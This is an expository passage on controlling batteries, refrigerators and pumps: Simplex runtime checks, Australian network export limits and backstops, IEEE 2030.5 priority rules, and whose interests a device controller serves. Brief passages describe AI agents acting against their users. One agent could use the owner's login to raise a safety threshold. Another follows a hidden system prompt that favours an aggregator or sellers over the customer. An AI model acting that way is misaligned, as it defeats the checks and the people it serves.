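Some limits also require the device to act. A vaccine refrigerator at 8 °C has to run its compressor, and if the network operator orders it to stop drawing power at that moment, no action satisfies both the limit and the order.

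### Checking a controller's choice before the device acts

Nobody can list in advance every action a learned controller or language-model agent might choose, so engineers add runtime assurance, a check that works while the device is running. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly, and a switch that selects which of them operates the machine. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. In a refrigerator, the complex controller might be a learned model that shifts cooling to hours when electricity is cheap, and the simple controller might be an ordinary thermostat.

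The switch has to act before the device reaches a limit. Let x be the device's present state, a the action that the complex controller proposes, and w any disturbance the engineers have planned for, such as a hot day. If f predicts the next state, the action passes only if

f(x, a, w) ∈ R for every w

where R contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the device safe. R is smaller than the set of safe states, because a device can be safe now and already past saving.

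Suppose the refrigerator warms by 0.1 °C a minute with the compressor off, and the compressor has to run for five minutes before the warming stops. If the switch checks once a minute, it must start the compressor at

8 − 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 7.4 °C

If the thermometer may read 0.3 °C too low, the threshold drops to 7.1 °C. The vaccine is still safe between 7.1 and 8 °C, but the learned model no longer determines what the device does in that range.

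The switch can block a bad proposal, replace it with the nearest permitted action (for example, cutting 5 kW of export to 1.5 kW), or hand over to the simple controller for a while. If a refrigerator returned control at 7.0 °C, it would soon be back at 7.1 °C, so an engineer might let the thermostat run until the air reaches 5 °C.

The advantage is that nobody has to prove anything about the learned model. Its maker can retrain the model, or an owner can replace it with a language-model agent, without reopening the safety case, provided the simple controller and the machine stay the same. The hard-coded check in Rüb and Gerhards's two-tier design applies the same idea to individual commands. The check works only if the complex controller cannot alter it. An agent that can use the owner's login to raise the 7.1 °C threshold has no effective limit.

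Sensors are a common weakness. If a pump's water-level sensor sticks at "full", a safety controller that reads the same sensor will let the pump run dry, so even a separately tested controller needs its own measurement. Motor current is a good candidate because it usually falls when a pump has no water to lift.

The model f can also be incomplete. The figure of 0.1 °C a minute assumes a closed door. With the door open, the air might warm by 1 °C a minute, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 2 °C. The vaccine is in danger of freezing at that temperature, so no threshold works and the designer needs a door alarm. Similarly, a battery's safety controller may track voltage, temperature and power perfectly and still allow a command to empty the battery an hour before a storm, because its model doesn't include the weather.

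Finally, a device's limits may leave it no permitted action. If the network operator orders a refrigerator at its 8 °C limit to stop, someone must have decided beforehand which limit to break. For a refrigerator holding vaccine, it should clearly be the network's, and the easiest solution is to keep such refrigerators out of the network operator's scheme. Even then, the compressor cannot run during a power cut, and the best the controller can do is call a person.

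Margins can also be too wide. If engineers plan for every conceivable disturbance, the simple controller will run the device most of the time, and the owner will have paid for a learned model that is rarely used.

### Network limits that change by the hour

Network operators traditionally give each house one permanent export limit. In Australia this is usually around 5 kW, according to an opinion piece in Renew Economy. A permanent limit has to suit the worst hour of the year, so it wastes capacity in most other hours.

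A dynamic operating envelope replaces it with export and import limits that change with grid conditions. Despite its name, it is only the network operator's part, N(t), of the operating envelope defined above. Suppose a street transformer can carry 20 kW back towards the substation and serves 40 homes, 20 exporting from batteries and 20 without batteries. At 17:00 the homes without batteries draw 0.5 kW each, or 10 kW in all, so the batteries can export 30 kW between them, or 1.5 kW each. At 18:00, when people are cooking, the homes without batteries draw 4 kW each, so the limit for each battery rises to 5 kW.

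Real calculations also have to account for voltage limits, which often restrict homes at the far end of a line more than those near the transformer. Engineers cannot settle on technical grounds whether it is fairer to give every home an equal share, which then wastes capacity, or to give unequal shares, which means that neighbours with the same equipment earn different amounts.

Australian operators send these limits using CSIP-AUS, a national version of the Californian guide described in the previous section. The *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (DER Integration API Technical Working Group, 2025), written by networks, retailers and manufacturers, describes how it works. The main change is that limits can apply to the whole site where it connects to the grid, whereas the Californian commands apply to the inverter, so a household under an export limit of 1.5 kW can still use as much of its own solar power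 as it likes. One controller on the site has to measure the flow and coordinate the devices behind the meter. If someone switches off an oven and the export jumps above the limit, the inverters have 15 seconds to bring it down.

Import limits work the same way but apply only to devices the controller manages. If a clinic exceeds its import limit, its battery and car charger must cut their draw, to zero if necessary. A vaccine refrigerator on an ordinary socket keeps running, even if the clinic remains over the limit. A site that has lost grid power and is running on its own battery is not expected to follow the network's commands.

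The system needs a working internet connection. In New South Wales, Ausgrid's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* requires installers to set a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW wherever the internet is unreliable, less than a third of the usual static limit. Much of the burden of a scheme meant to let people export more therefore falls on households with poor internet. Renew Economy describes flexible export limits as fully implemented in South Australia but introduced slowly and inconsistently elsewhere.

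### Two hours of export, worked through

A home battery can store 13.5 kWh and charge or discharge at up to 5 kW. At 17:00 it holds 10.8 kWh, of which the owner has reserved 2.7 kWh for power cuts. The house uses a steady 1 kW. The aggregator asks for 5 kW of export for two hours, or 10 kWh in total. The network operator limits export to 1.5 kW in the first hour and 5 kW in the second. This example ignores losses.

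| | 17:00 to 18:00 | 18:00 to 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Export the aggregator requests | 5 kW | 5 kW |
| Export the network operator allows | 1.5 kW | 5 kW |
| Battery power left after supplying the house | 4 kW | 4 kW |
| Actual export | 1.5 kW | 4 kW |
| Total battery output | 2.5 kW | 5 kW |
| Charge at the end of the hour | 8.3 kWh | 3.3 kWh |

The battery exports 5.5 kWh of the 10 kWh requested and finishes 0.6 kWh above the owner's reserve. The network operator's limit restricts exports in the first hour. In the second hour, the battery's 5 kW power rating restricts them, because 1 kW of that goes to the house.

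The network limit reduced the battery's total export by only 0.6 kWh and moved much of the rest to the second hour. Without the limit, the battery would have exported 4 kWh in the first hour and had 5.8 kWh left. It could then have exported only 2.1 kWh in the second hour before reaching the reserve, for a total of 6.1 kWh.

A larger reserve reduces exports much more. If the owner reserves half the capacity (6.75 kWh), only 4.05 kWh is available. The house uses 2 kWh of this, so the battery exports 2.05 kWh, with 1.5 kWh in the first hour and 0.55 kWh in the second.

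That result assumes the controller supplies the house before exporting for the whole two hours. The controller could instead discharge at full power from 18:00. It would then reach the reserve after about 19 minutes, having exported 2.74 kWh in total, and the house would buy 0.69 kWh from the grid during the rest of the hour. Both schedules respect every limit, so the envelope does not determine which one to use. That depends on whose benefit the controller pursues, which the next section covers.

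In practice the export would rise gradually from 18:00. The default ramp in Australia is 16.67 per cent of rated power a minute, so this battery would take three minutes to add 2.5 kW. More seriously, an aggregator that had sold 10 kWh would be 4.5 kWh short. To avoid this, it needs to know the network's limits and the owner's reserve before it bids. A change to the rules of Australia's national electricity market addresses part of this problem. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group notes that the change requires network operators to consult certain companies that bid such devices into the market about how to include the network's limits in their bids.

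### The emergency backstop

A dynamic operating envelope protects local wires, while Australia's emergency backstop protects the whole power system. On a mild, sunny day, when people use little heating or cooling, rooftop panels can supply nearly all the electricity a state uses. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reported on 1 September that demand from the grid had fallen to 2 MW in one state, with rooftop solar providing 99.9 per cent of supply. Such low demand is dangerous because supply must equal demand at every moment, and some large power stations that help keep the grid stable cannot run below a minimum output.

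According to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, the market operator, AEMO, warns the network companies when it forecasts a period of very low demand. It first has large generators produce less, or large customers use more. If this does not restore the balance, AEMO instructs the network companies to reduce exports from rooftop solar or pause its generation. They lift the restriction when AEMO tells them that the emergency is over. The network companies may not use the backstop on their own initiative.

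CSIP-AUS provides four signals for this purpose, which network companies can use alone or in combination.

| Signal | What the managed devices must do | What it means for a managed battery |
|---|---|---|
| Zero export limit | Let no power flow from the site to the grid | It can charge from the panels and supply the house |
| Zero generation limit | Produce no net power as a group | It can charge, and the panels may run to supply it |
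| De-energise | Stop producing and consuming power | It cannot charge |
| Disconnect | Separate electrically from the grid supply | It cannot charge |

The DER Integration API Technical Working Group gives an example of a 3 kW generation limit. A house has a managed battery, managed solar panels and older solar panels that are not managed. If the battery is charging at 1 kW, the managed panels may produce 4 kW, because the battery and managed panels together add only 3 kW. The limit does not restrict the older panels, so network companies cannot assume that a house with a zero limit produces nothing.

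The stronger signals can make the problem worse. On a day with too much solar power, a charging battery helps by absorbing the excess, and an order to de-energise would stop it. The working group regards de-energising and disconnection as last resorts, to be used after export limits and similar measures have failed. It suggests disconnection for cases where the electrical connection is the danger, such as a cyberattack that uses home devices against the grid.

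AEMO had recommended a backstop in every mainland region of the national market by spring 2025, according to the NSW Government's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism and CER Installer Portal Consultation Report* (2025). Western Australia, South Australia, Queensland and Victoria already have one, and New South Wales is now phasing it in. Ausgrid, which runs part of the state's network, will have installers test new systems from 30 November 2026, postcode by postcode. All new and upgraded solar systems of up to 200 kW must be ready by 22 February 2027. Their inverters must follow a 2025 edition of the Australian specification SA TS 5573, according to Endeavour Energy's *What’s changing from late‑2026*.

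The scheme exempts the roughly one million homes and small businesses in New South Wales that already have solar panels, unless they upgrade. According to the NSW Government, it covers a battery that shares an inverter with solar panels, but not one that an owner adds with its own inverter. The backstop will therefore be weak there at first and strengthen as people replace their equipment.

Installers test each new connection, but those tests do not show that many systems will respond together in an emergency. *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, 2026) reported in August on a plan to test the backstop by switching off rooftop systems. The article calls such shutdowns a blunt but necessary option. Regular drills seem worth the small loss of solar power, since an untested last resort may not work when it is needed.

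### Which command wins

Limits determine which commands a device must not follow. Two permissible commands can still conflict, and IEEE 2030.5, the messaging standard behind both CSIP and CSIP-AUS, has a priority rule for such conflicts.

The utility can assign each battery to as many as 15 groups, such as everything in its territory, everything on one local line and everything at one address. Each group that the utility wants to control has a programme, which holds the group's commands and a number called primacy. The programme with the lower number takes precedence. In the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group's sample data, the programme for the whole territory has a primacy of 89 and the one for a single connection point has 83, so local commands override general ones. The working group expects this to be usual, because a local line may have a problem that the rest of the system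 does not.

Primacy matters only when two commands concern the same function. In the guide's example, an inverter receives a command for its address to change its power factor, a setting that affects voltage, and a command for the whole line to limit real power. The inverter carries out both because they concern different functions.

The same logic applies to the battery in the worked example. A command to discharge at 5 kW and a 1.5 kW limit on export are different functions, so the battery has to satisfy both, regardless of which has the lower ranking number. It therefore exports 1.5 kW.

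When two programmes set the same kind of limit, the limit from the programme with the lower number applies even if it is looser, whereas in the operating envelope defined above the tighter limit always prevails. If the programme for the line caps an inverter's output at 1.5 kW and the programme for the address, which has the lower number, caps it at 5 kW, the inverter follows the 5 kW cap. The utility therefore has to make sure that its local limits already take account of conditions further up the line.

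The outcome can also depend on when a command arrives. In a case like one the guide works through, a low-priority command runs from 3 to 10 o'clock, and a high-priority command for the same function runs from 6 to 9.

| Situation | What the battery does |
|---|---|
| The high-priority command arrives before 3 o'clock | It ignores the low-priority command altogether and uses its default setting until 6 and again from 9 |
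| The high-priority command arrives after 3 o'clock | It follows the low-priority command from 3 to 6, the high-priority one from 6 to 9, and then its default setting |
| The same, under the 2023 edition of the standard | It also returns to the low-priority command from 9 to 10 |

During the changeover to the 2023 edition, CSIP-AUS allows either behaviour after 9 o'clock. Two batteries on the same street could receive identical commands and behave differently for an hour, with both complying with the standard. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group asks utilities to avoid sending commands that overlap in this way.

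The guides break ties between commands differently. The Californian guide recommends that the most recently received command prevail, but leaves the decision to the aggregator or the device. The Australian guide goes by when each command was created. The two rules give different results when an older command is delayed and arrives last.

Ganti and Vasudevan (2025), in *IEEE 2030.5*, argue that primacy lets one battery serve several programmes at once, with an "explicit and testable" order among them. They published the article with the SunSpec Alliance, a trade body that develops standards for such devices and promotes this standard. Their main point is sound, because without a common rule each manufacturer would settle conflicts in its own way and a utility could not predict the result. But the "predictable outcomes" they also promise require utilities to know which edition of the standard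 a device follows and when each command reached it.

The standards are still changing. According to its IEEE working group, the 2023 edition of IEEE 2030.5 no longer requires particular control functions, so other documents have to specify which commands a battery must support. The SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5 CSIP Sub-Profiles Library* (2026) does this for several uses, including energy storage, site limits on import and export, and the Australian rules. It reached test status in January 2026, so it is ready for field trials and early deployments but is not yet an approved standard.

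### Who sets the numbers

The utility creates the programmes and gives each one a primacy number. It can change these numbers later, and the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group expects utilities to do so from time to time. Aggregators and devices must watch for changes. The guide does not require anyone to tell the owner, so whether an owner can see the ranking depends on the utility, the aggregator and the app.

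The owner also has no programme, and so no number. Under the guide, a device follows the highest-priority command "subject to the systems capability, contracts and self-protection requirements". Of these exceptions, only "contracts" could cover the owner's 2.7 kWh reserve. Like the 30 per cent floor in the Californian example, the reserve is secure only if somebody has set it in software.

Commands from a virtual power plant may also bypass the primacy numbers, because an aggregator usually sends them through its own system, where primacy does not apply. In Australia, the network operator's connection contract takes priority over a virtual power plant's signal if the two conflict. A future version of CSIP-AUS may carry virtual power plant commands too, and someone will then have to decide how they rank against the network operator's commands.

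The utility has good reasons to choose the numbers. It knows the state of the wires, and thousands of owners who each put their own house first could overload a line. But these reasons rarely justify secrecy. An app could easily show which programmes a battery belongs to, who runs each one, how they rank and which one is limiting the battery now. The owner of the battery in the worked example would then know why it exported 1.5 kW at 17:00 when the aggregator had asked for 5 kW.

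### A limit with a guaranteed minimum

Germany has settled some of these questions by law. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act allows a network operator to reduce the power that certain devices draw when the local grid is at risk of overload. The Federal Network Agency set the detailed terms in November 2023. Since 1 January 2024 they have applied to new heat pumps, private car chargers, room air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW from the low-voltage grid. They do not cover a cold store's compressor or an irrigation pump, and the operator may not reduce the household's other demand. Section 14a does not restrict exports to the grid, so it would not have affected the worked example.

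The operator may not cut a device to zero. Each device that it controls directly keeps at least 4.2 kW. If the household has an energy manager that coordinates n devices, the guaranteed total in kilowatts is

P = 4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2

where g allows for the fact that the devices rarely all run at full power together. It is 0.8 for two devices and falls in steps to 0.45 for nine or more. (Large heat pumps and air conditioners have a separate formula.) A household with an 11 kW car charger and a 5 kW battery can normally draw 16 kW for them. During a restriction it keeps 4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2, or 7.56 kW, and may use its own solar power on top.

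In return, the household pays lower network charges, whether or not the operator intervenes. It can take a flat reduction, worth roughly €110 to €190 a year depending on the area, or a 60 per cent cut in the network charge per kilowatt-hour for devices with their own meter. Since April 2025, households with the flat reduction have also been able to choose network charges that vary with the time of day. The operator may no longer refuse or delay connecting such a device because the local grid is short of capacity.

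The operator must normally base a restriction on the measured state of its grid. Until the end of 2028, an operator without those measurements may instead restrict devices on a schedule, for no more than two hours a day. Operators must also publish where they have intervened, which gives owners more information than a primacy number they don't see.

Owners get the same flat fee reduction however much power they lose. A 5 kW battery under direct control loses at most 0.8 kW of charging power, while an 11 kW car charger loses up to 6.8 kW. For new devices, the reduction compensates owners for a restriction they cannot refuse, but they know in advance the minimum power the network operator must leave them. Australia's backstop guarantees no minimum. It can cut exports to zero or disconnect the equipment, although it is meant only for rare emergencies.

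When an energy manager controls the devices, Section 14a fixes only their total power. The manager could split the 7.56 kW into 5 kW for the battery and 2.56 kW for the car, or give all of it to the car. An aggregator that wants a full battery for the evening peak and a driver who has to leave at six would choose differently.

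## Defining whose benefit the device pursues

The energy manager in the German example obeys the household, but this does not determine whether it should charge the battery or the car. A controller with more than one permitted action needs a basis for choosing, and almost any basis favours one party over another. A device's beneficiaries are the parties its controller should favour.

### Where a beneficiary appears in the software

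A beneficiary can appear in the quantity the controller maximises, in a constraint it may not break, or in the order in which the device shares scarce output. A general form is

maximise w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … over all a in E(t), with uᵢ(a) ≥ mᵢ for every party i

Here, a is an action, E(t) is the operating envelope, uᵢ(a) is the benefit to party i, wᵢ is the weight on that benefit, and mᵢ is the minimum benefit party i must get. A strict order of service is the extreme case, where each party's weight is so large that nothing lower in the order can outweigh it. A party with no weight, no minimum and no place in the order is not a beneficiary, even if it owns the device.

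Few devices contain such a formula. If a device follows a fixed rule, an engineer did the weighing in advance and the device contains only the result, such as a thermostat setting of 5 °C. A learned controller's weighting comes from the score its developers trained it on, so a model trained to cut electricity bills favours whoever pays the bill. A language-model agent may have only the instruction "keep costs down", which does not specify whose costs.

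The choice of whose benefit to pursue matters for the home battery with the larger reserve. It could supply 4.05 kWh between 17:00 and 19:00, and two schedules satisfied every limit. Suppose each exported kilowatt-hour earns A$1.00, each kilowatt-hour from the grid costs the household A$0.30, and the household receives 20 per cent of the export revenue.

| | Supply the house first | Full power from 18:00 |
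|---|---|---|
| Export | 2.05 kWh | 2.74 kWh |
| Power the house buys before 19:00 | 0 | 0.69 kWh |
| Aggregator's income | A$1.64 | A$2.19 |
| Household's income less purchases | A$0.41 | A$0.34 |

The household does slightly better if the battery supplies the house first, and the aggregator does much better if it doesn't.

### Why obeying a principal does not settle the matter

Both the household and the aggregator are principals of this battery, and neither has given an instruction that rules out either schedule, so whoever wrote the scheduling software decides which one the battery follows.

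Even when instructions are complete, the party giving them may not be the beneficiary. For example, the shipping line sets the temperature of the container carrying the health ministry's vaccine. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, defines a principal as someone "on whose behalf an agent acts" and to whom the agent is accountable. This definition suits a personal assistant, but it combines two roles that different parties hold in the container example.

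A principal can also give instructions that another principal never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Companies that deploy language models routinely put instructions that users don't see in a system prompt, and one published set of rules for models ranks the platform's instructions above the user's. An aggregator could offer its customers an agent, invite them to ask it for the lowest bill, and use the system prompt to tell it to export power whenever the company is short. An agent that followed those rules would put the company's instruction first, even when this raised the customer's bill.

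A single owner with no aggregator can still have conflicting interests. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an August 2026 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage argues that a faithful agent may serve the wrong principal because one person contains several principals. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 treated self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. Suppose an owner decides in spring to keep the battery half full throughout the storm season, then taps "sell" one hot evening when the price is high. An agent that follows the latest tap puts the owner's choice that evening ahead of the decision made in spring.

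Schrage's remedy is a charter, standing instructions that state the agent's purpose, authority and constraints, and when it must ask again. If a request breaks an earlier commitment, the agent shows the owner the conflict and asks what has changed. If the owner answers that a storm is no longer forecast, for example, the sale goes ahead.

Schrage has not tested this on a device, and accepts that many people may prefer agents that just do things. Being asked about every sale would be intolerable, but being asked only before a sale that cuts into the storm reserve would take the owner a few seconds a year. A charter of this kind helps owners to be consistent, but it does not specify how the agent should weigh their interests against anyone else's.

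### What the household must earn from its battery

With the smaller reserve, the battery exported 5.5 kWh over the two hours. At A$1.00 per kilowatt-hour this earns A$5.50. The household later buys the same 5.5 kWh back at A$0.30, which costs A$1.65. If its share of the revenue is s, its gain in dollars is

5.50 × s − 1.65

This is positive only if s is more than 30 per cent. The break-even share is the buying price divided by the selling price, provided the household would have used all the energy sold, here 5.5 kWh, itself. If it would have used only 3 kWh before its panels refilled the battery, the cost falls to A$0.90 and the break-even share to about 16 per cent.

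By 19:00 the exports have also used up five and a half hours of the household's backup at 1 kW. Suppose the owner would pay A$50 to avoid an outage long enough for this to matter. The lost backup is then worth 10 cents on an ordinary evening, when the chance of such an outage is 1 in 500, and A$5 on a stormy evening, when the chance is 1 in 10. That A$5 is more than the A$3.85 the household would gain even if it kept all the revenue.

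The buying price also changes. The highest peak tariff in Ausgrid's area has risen from 44.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2022 to over 75 cents, according to *Charging ahead* by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market. At 75 cents, the household needs 75 per cent of the revenue to break even.

Many Australian programmes pay a fixed rate rather than a percentage. SolarQuotes' *Virtual Power Plant (VPP) Comparison Table* lists the terms of 13 programmes as of August 2026. Origin Energy owns the site and runs one of the programmes. The table below applies some of these rates to the 5.5 kWh example. It leaves out flat payments and ordinary export credits, and assumes the whole export counts as an event that qualifies for payment.

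| Programme | Rate per kWh | Gain if power costs A$0.30 | Gain if power costs A$0.75 | Charge kept for the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin Battery Lite | A$1.00, up to 200 kWh a year | A$3.85 | A$1.38 | 20% |
| AGL, customer's own battery | A$1.00, up to 250 kWh a year | A$3.85 | A$1.38 | 20% for most brands |
| Synergy | A$0.70 | A$2.20 | −A$0.28 | Owner decides |
| Plico, New South Wales | A$0.50 | A$1.10 | −A$1.38 | Owner decides |
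| Diamond Energy WATTBANK | A$0.30 | 0 | −A$2.48 | None specified |

Flat payments can outweigh these differences. Diamond Energy, for example, adds a yearly credit of A$250 to A$450. ENGIE pays about A$20 a month in New South Wales, and in return may charge, discharge or hold up to 400 kWh over 12 months. If it used the whole allowance for exports, the payment would work out to about 60 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household on a flat payment gains when the operator uses the battery less, whereas a good rate per kilowatt-hour gives both a reason to use it more. If a rate has a yearly cap, an owner should check whether the operator stops using the battery at the cap or only stops paying.

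A payment that passes the break-even test is not necessarily fair. Energy Consumers Australia's *Why households adopt batteries and why many aren’t joining a VPP* (2026) reports that the wholesale price in New South Wales reached its legal maximum of A$20,300 per megawatt-hour (A$20.30 per kWh) on 25 November 2025. At that price, 5.5 kWh is worth A$111.65. A household paid A$1.00 per kWh would receive A$5.50, about 5 per cent of that value, and still be better off than if it had exported nothing.

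Operators can reply that such prices are rare. Wholesale prices in the state stayed below 15 cents in 98 per cent of trading intervals from December 2025 to April 2026. An operator that pays A$1.00 at those times loses money, so operators use the batteries sparingly. *Competition a key to VPP development*, from the industry's trade body, the Australian Energy Council, puts average use at about 16 kWh per customer a year, roughly three evenings like the one in the example. The median credit for taking part is about A$55 a quarter, according to Energy Consumers Australia, so operators seem to be paying mostly to have the battery available.

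Some evenings are worse for customers than the average suggests. Energy Consumers Australia cites a customer whose battery AGL discharged to 5 per cent. In a 13.5 kWh battery, that would run a house drawing 1 kW for about 40 minutes. The customer then had to pay a demand charge, a fee based on a household's highest draw from the grid. AGL helped the power system by supplying electricity when it was scarce, but an aggregator that maximises export revenue has no reason to account for a demand charge unless the contract requires it to.

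Customers in these programmes have lower bills. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) found median annual bills A$762 to A$1,093 below those of ordinary customers, according to Michael West Media's *Watchdog warns battery gripes could undermine trust* (2026). Customers with solar panels and a battery but no programme paid A$329 to A$909 less than ordinary customers. The gap between the two groups does not measure how much joining saves, because households that join may have larger batteries or watch their bills more closely. Energy Consumers Australia attributes over 60 per cent of participants' savings to buying less power from the grid, and a battery achieves much of that reduction without an aggregator. Most participants probably gain from joining, but by less than the full difference between their bills and those of ordinary customers.

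Customers differ in how much control they give up. Mehra interviewed a Sydney participant who made nearly A$800 from exports in 2025 and can override the operator. But the ACCC found that operators have "significant discretion" over how they use the batteries, while customers bear most of the risk.

A contract that divides the net gain instead of the revenue could reduce the conflict. If the aggregator takes 80 per cent of revenue in the 5.5 kWh example, it earns A$4.40 and the household loses A$0.55, so the aggregator still has a reason to export. If they divide the net gain of A$3.85, the aggregator earns nothing from an export that costs the household more than it brings in. CheckWatt, a Swedish aggregator, charges 20 per cent of the "value created" plus €5 a month, so the owner gains only if the battery creates more than €6.25 of value a month. The percentage matters less than whether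 "value created" subtracts the cost of power the household has to buy back.

An aggregator also has to choose which households to call on. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) points out that an aggregator maximising short-run profit will keep calling on the most flexible customers. In the paper's mathematical model, spreading the calls more evenly can raise long-run profit, because customers who have recently taken part are more likely to remain available, and the aggregator can sell that extra capacity when prices are extreme. This holds only under certain prices and energy requirements, and only if customers actually respond that way.

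### Cheap cooling and spoiled cargo

A carrier that pays for electricity and a cargo owner who bears the cost of spoilage have a similar conflict. Let e be the carrier's saving from running a container warmer on one voyage, q the added chance of spoilage, V the value of the cargo, and L the most the carrier would have to pay for losing it. Running warmer benefits the carrier if

e > q × L

but benefits the two parties together only if

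e > q × V

Suppose the warmer setting saves the carrier $60 but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoilage, the vaccine is worth $1 million, and the contract caps the carrier's liability at $50,000. The carrier's expected payment is $50, so it gains $10 on average. A controller that minimises the carrier's costs would therefore choose the warmer setting, even though the expected loss of vaccine is $1,000, of which the owner bears $950.

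Energy savings do not always put the cargo at risk. Wageningen University and the shipping line Maersk developed a control method for chilled produce called Quest, which varies the air temperature and slows the fans when possible. They reported that it cut energy use by more than half without loss of quality. Nomad Foods, the owner of Birds Eye, and the laboratory Campden BRI compared storage temperatures for frozen food and found that −15 °C used about 10 per cent less energy than the usual −18 °C, with no noticeable change in safety, taste or texture.

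Neither result applies to vaccines, and tests with the power on do not measure the safety margin in a breakdown. Without cooling, the 20-tonne frozen load in the first section warms by one degree about every five and a half hours, so if it starts at −15 °C instead of −18 °C, it reaches any given warmer temperature about 16 hours sooner. The cargo owner loses that time, while the carrier keeps the energy saving. The contract could make the carrier liable for the cargo's full value, or let the cargo owner choose the temperature and pay for the electricity.

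The World Health Organization (WHO) has settled a related conflict through equipment design. Some clinics without reliable electricity have vaccine refrigerators that run directly from solar panels. The panels are large enough to run the refrigerator on dull days, so on bright days they produce surplus power that staff could use for other things. WHO's *Solar direct drive surplus energy harvest control* (2016) says the control unit that shares this power must put the refrigerator ahead of all other loads in every mode of operation. If the unit fails, the refrigerator must keep receiving power.

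The definition of surplus includes power left over while the compressor runs, power produced while the refrigerator needs none, and power from sunlight too weak to run the compressor. The last of these lets a nurse charge a phone early in the morning without taking power needed to cool the vaccines. One switch turns off both the refrigerator and the other loads, so nobody can get more power for a television by turning off the refrigerator.

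WHO's *Solar Direct Drive Basic Energy Harvest Control devices* (2021) sets simpler rules for a single USB port, which may supply at most 5 watts and 60 watt-hours a day (12 hours at full output), mainly to a temperature monitor. The refrigerator must pass its usual tests with this load connected throughout. The device does not need to keep ranking the port against the refrigerator, because the port draws too little power to endanger the vaccines.

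### One farm's yield and everyone's water

Pumps that each maximise their own owner's profit can leave all the owners poorer. Suppose 20 farmers share an aquifer. An extra cubic metre of water adds 10 cents to a farmer's crop and costs 4 cents in electricity. It also lowers the water table, which raises the farmers' pumping costs by 8 cents in total, or 0.4 cents each. The farmer who pumps it gains 5.6 cents, so a controller that maximises that farmer's profit runs the pump. If all 20 farmers pump an extra cubic metre, each loses 2 cents.

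If all 20 farmers pump an extra 1,000 cubic metres, each gains A$60 from the crop after paying for electricity. But the combined 20,000 cubic metres adds A$80 to each farmer's pumping costs, so each loses A$20. Households with shallow wells may lose their water altogether. Better controllers make this worse if each one serves a single farm, because they find every profitable hour to pump. The remedy has to come from outside the farm, as a limit or a charge on the water.

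A water utility has a similar conflict within its own network. Engineers measure pressure as head, the height to which it could lift water. The energy needed to pump one cubic metre, in kilowatt-hours, is about

0.00272 × H / η

where H is the head in metres and η the pump's efficiency. At 70 per cent efficiency, a head of 50 metres takes 0.195 kWh and a head of 40 metres takes 0.156 kWh, a fifth less. Suppose 90 homes near the pump have 35 metres of head at their taps and 10 homes at the far end have 15. Lowering the pump's head by 10 metres reduces the average from 33 to 23, which may look acceptable. The ten distant homes are left with 5 metres, barely enough for an upstairs tap.

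The utility can save energy more fairly by measuring pressure at the farthest tap. Suppose that tap is 15 metres above the pump and needs 15 metres of head, and friction in the pipes takes another 20 metres at peak flow. The pump must then supply 50 metres. Friction falls roughly with the square of the flow, so at half flow it takes only 5 metres, and the pump can drop to 35. The utility then uses 30 per cent less energy per cubic metre, and the farthest home keeps its pressure.

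### Ways to settle the conflict

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, notes that deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance decision that engineers cannot make alone. Engineers and lawyers can implement that decision in several ways, each of which suits some devices better than others.

A weighted sum works well when the benefits are easy to compare and the parties can compensate one another. For the home battery, counting everyone's dollars equally means exporting whenever the price is above the household's A$0.30. This produces the largest total to share, but the total may go to the wrong party. If the household receives 20 per cent of the revenue and the export price is A$1, each exported kilowatt-hour costs the household 10 cents net and earns the aggregator 80. Even a controller that counts the household's dollars seven times as heavily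 as the aggregator's would still export. In a weighted sum, enough small savings can also outweigh a serious harm, as in the homes at the end of the pipe.

Strict priority is best when one need is urgent and limited. A vaccine refrigerator needs only a limited amount of cooling, so putting it first still leaves power for others. Strict priority works badly when the first user can always use more. If "the house first" includes an electric car, nothing may be left to export. It also lets a trivial benefit outrank a large one. A battery that always supplies the house first saves the household A$0.30 per kilowatt-hour, even when the grid would pay A$20.30 for the same energy.

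Guaranteed minimums protect the essentials and leave the rest open to trade. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026) cites Base Power, a company that leases batteries to households, operates them as a group and keeps each one above 20 per cent charge. For a 13.5 kWh battery that is 2.7 kWh, the same as the smaller reserve in the example. But a controller set up to earn revenue will often discharge the battery to the minimum, and 2.7 kWh may be far too little before a storm. In a severe shortage, there may not be enough energy to meet everyone's minimum, so the controller also needs an order of priority.

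A duty of loyalty obliges whoever operates the device to act in the beneficiary's interest. Its advantage is that it covers situations nobody foresaw, such as the demand charge that followed AGL's discharge. The ACCC has recommended an overarching duty that would make energy providers responsible for delivering benefits to customers, and Energy Consumers Australia supports such a duty, along with a minimum share of revenue. According to Blockchain Commons, which develops identity tools, Utah has passed a law requiring companies that process a person's digital identity to act in that person's best interest.

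Loyalty is harder to apply when an operator owes it to thousands of households and must choose which half of their batteries to discharge. It also protects only the people to whom it is owed, which is why the 20 controllers on the shared aquifer cause damage even though each is loyal to its own user.

A vote or a public rule can include people who own no device. Villagers who depend on an aquifer could agree on a yearly total, give each farm a quota and set some water aside for shallow wells. In the example, a ban on the extra pumping would leave every farmer A$20 better off. But a majority can vote for rules that harm a minority. The 90 homes near the utility's pump could choose lower bills and leave the other ten without enough pressure, so voters should not be able to override some minimum standards. A vote also leaves out people who will need the aquifer in 30 years.

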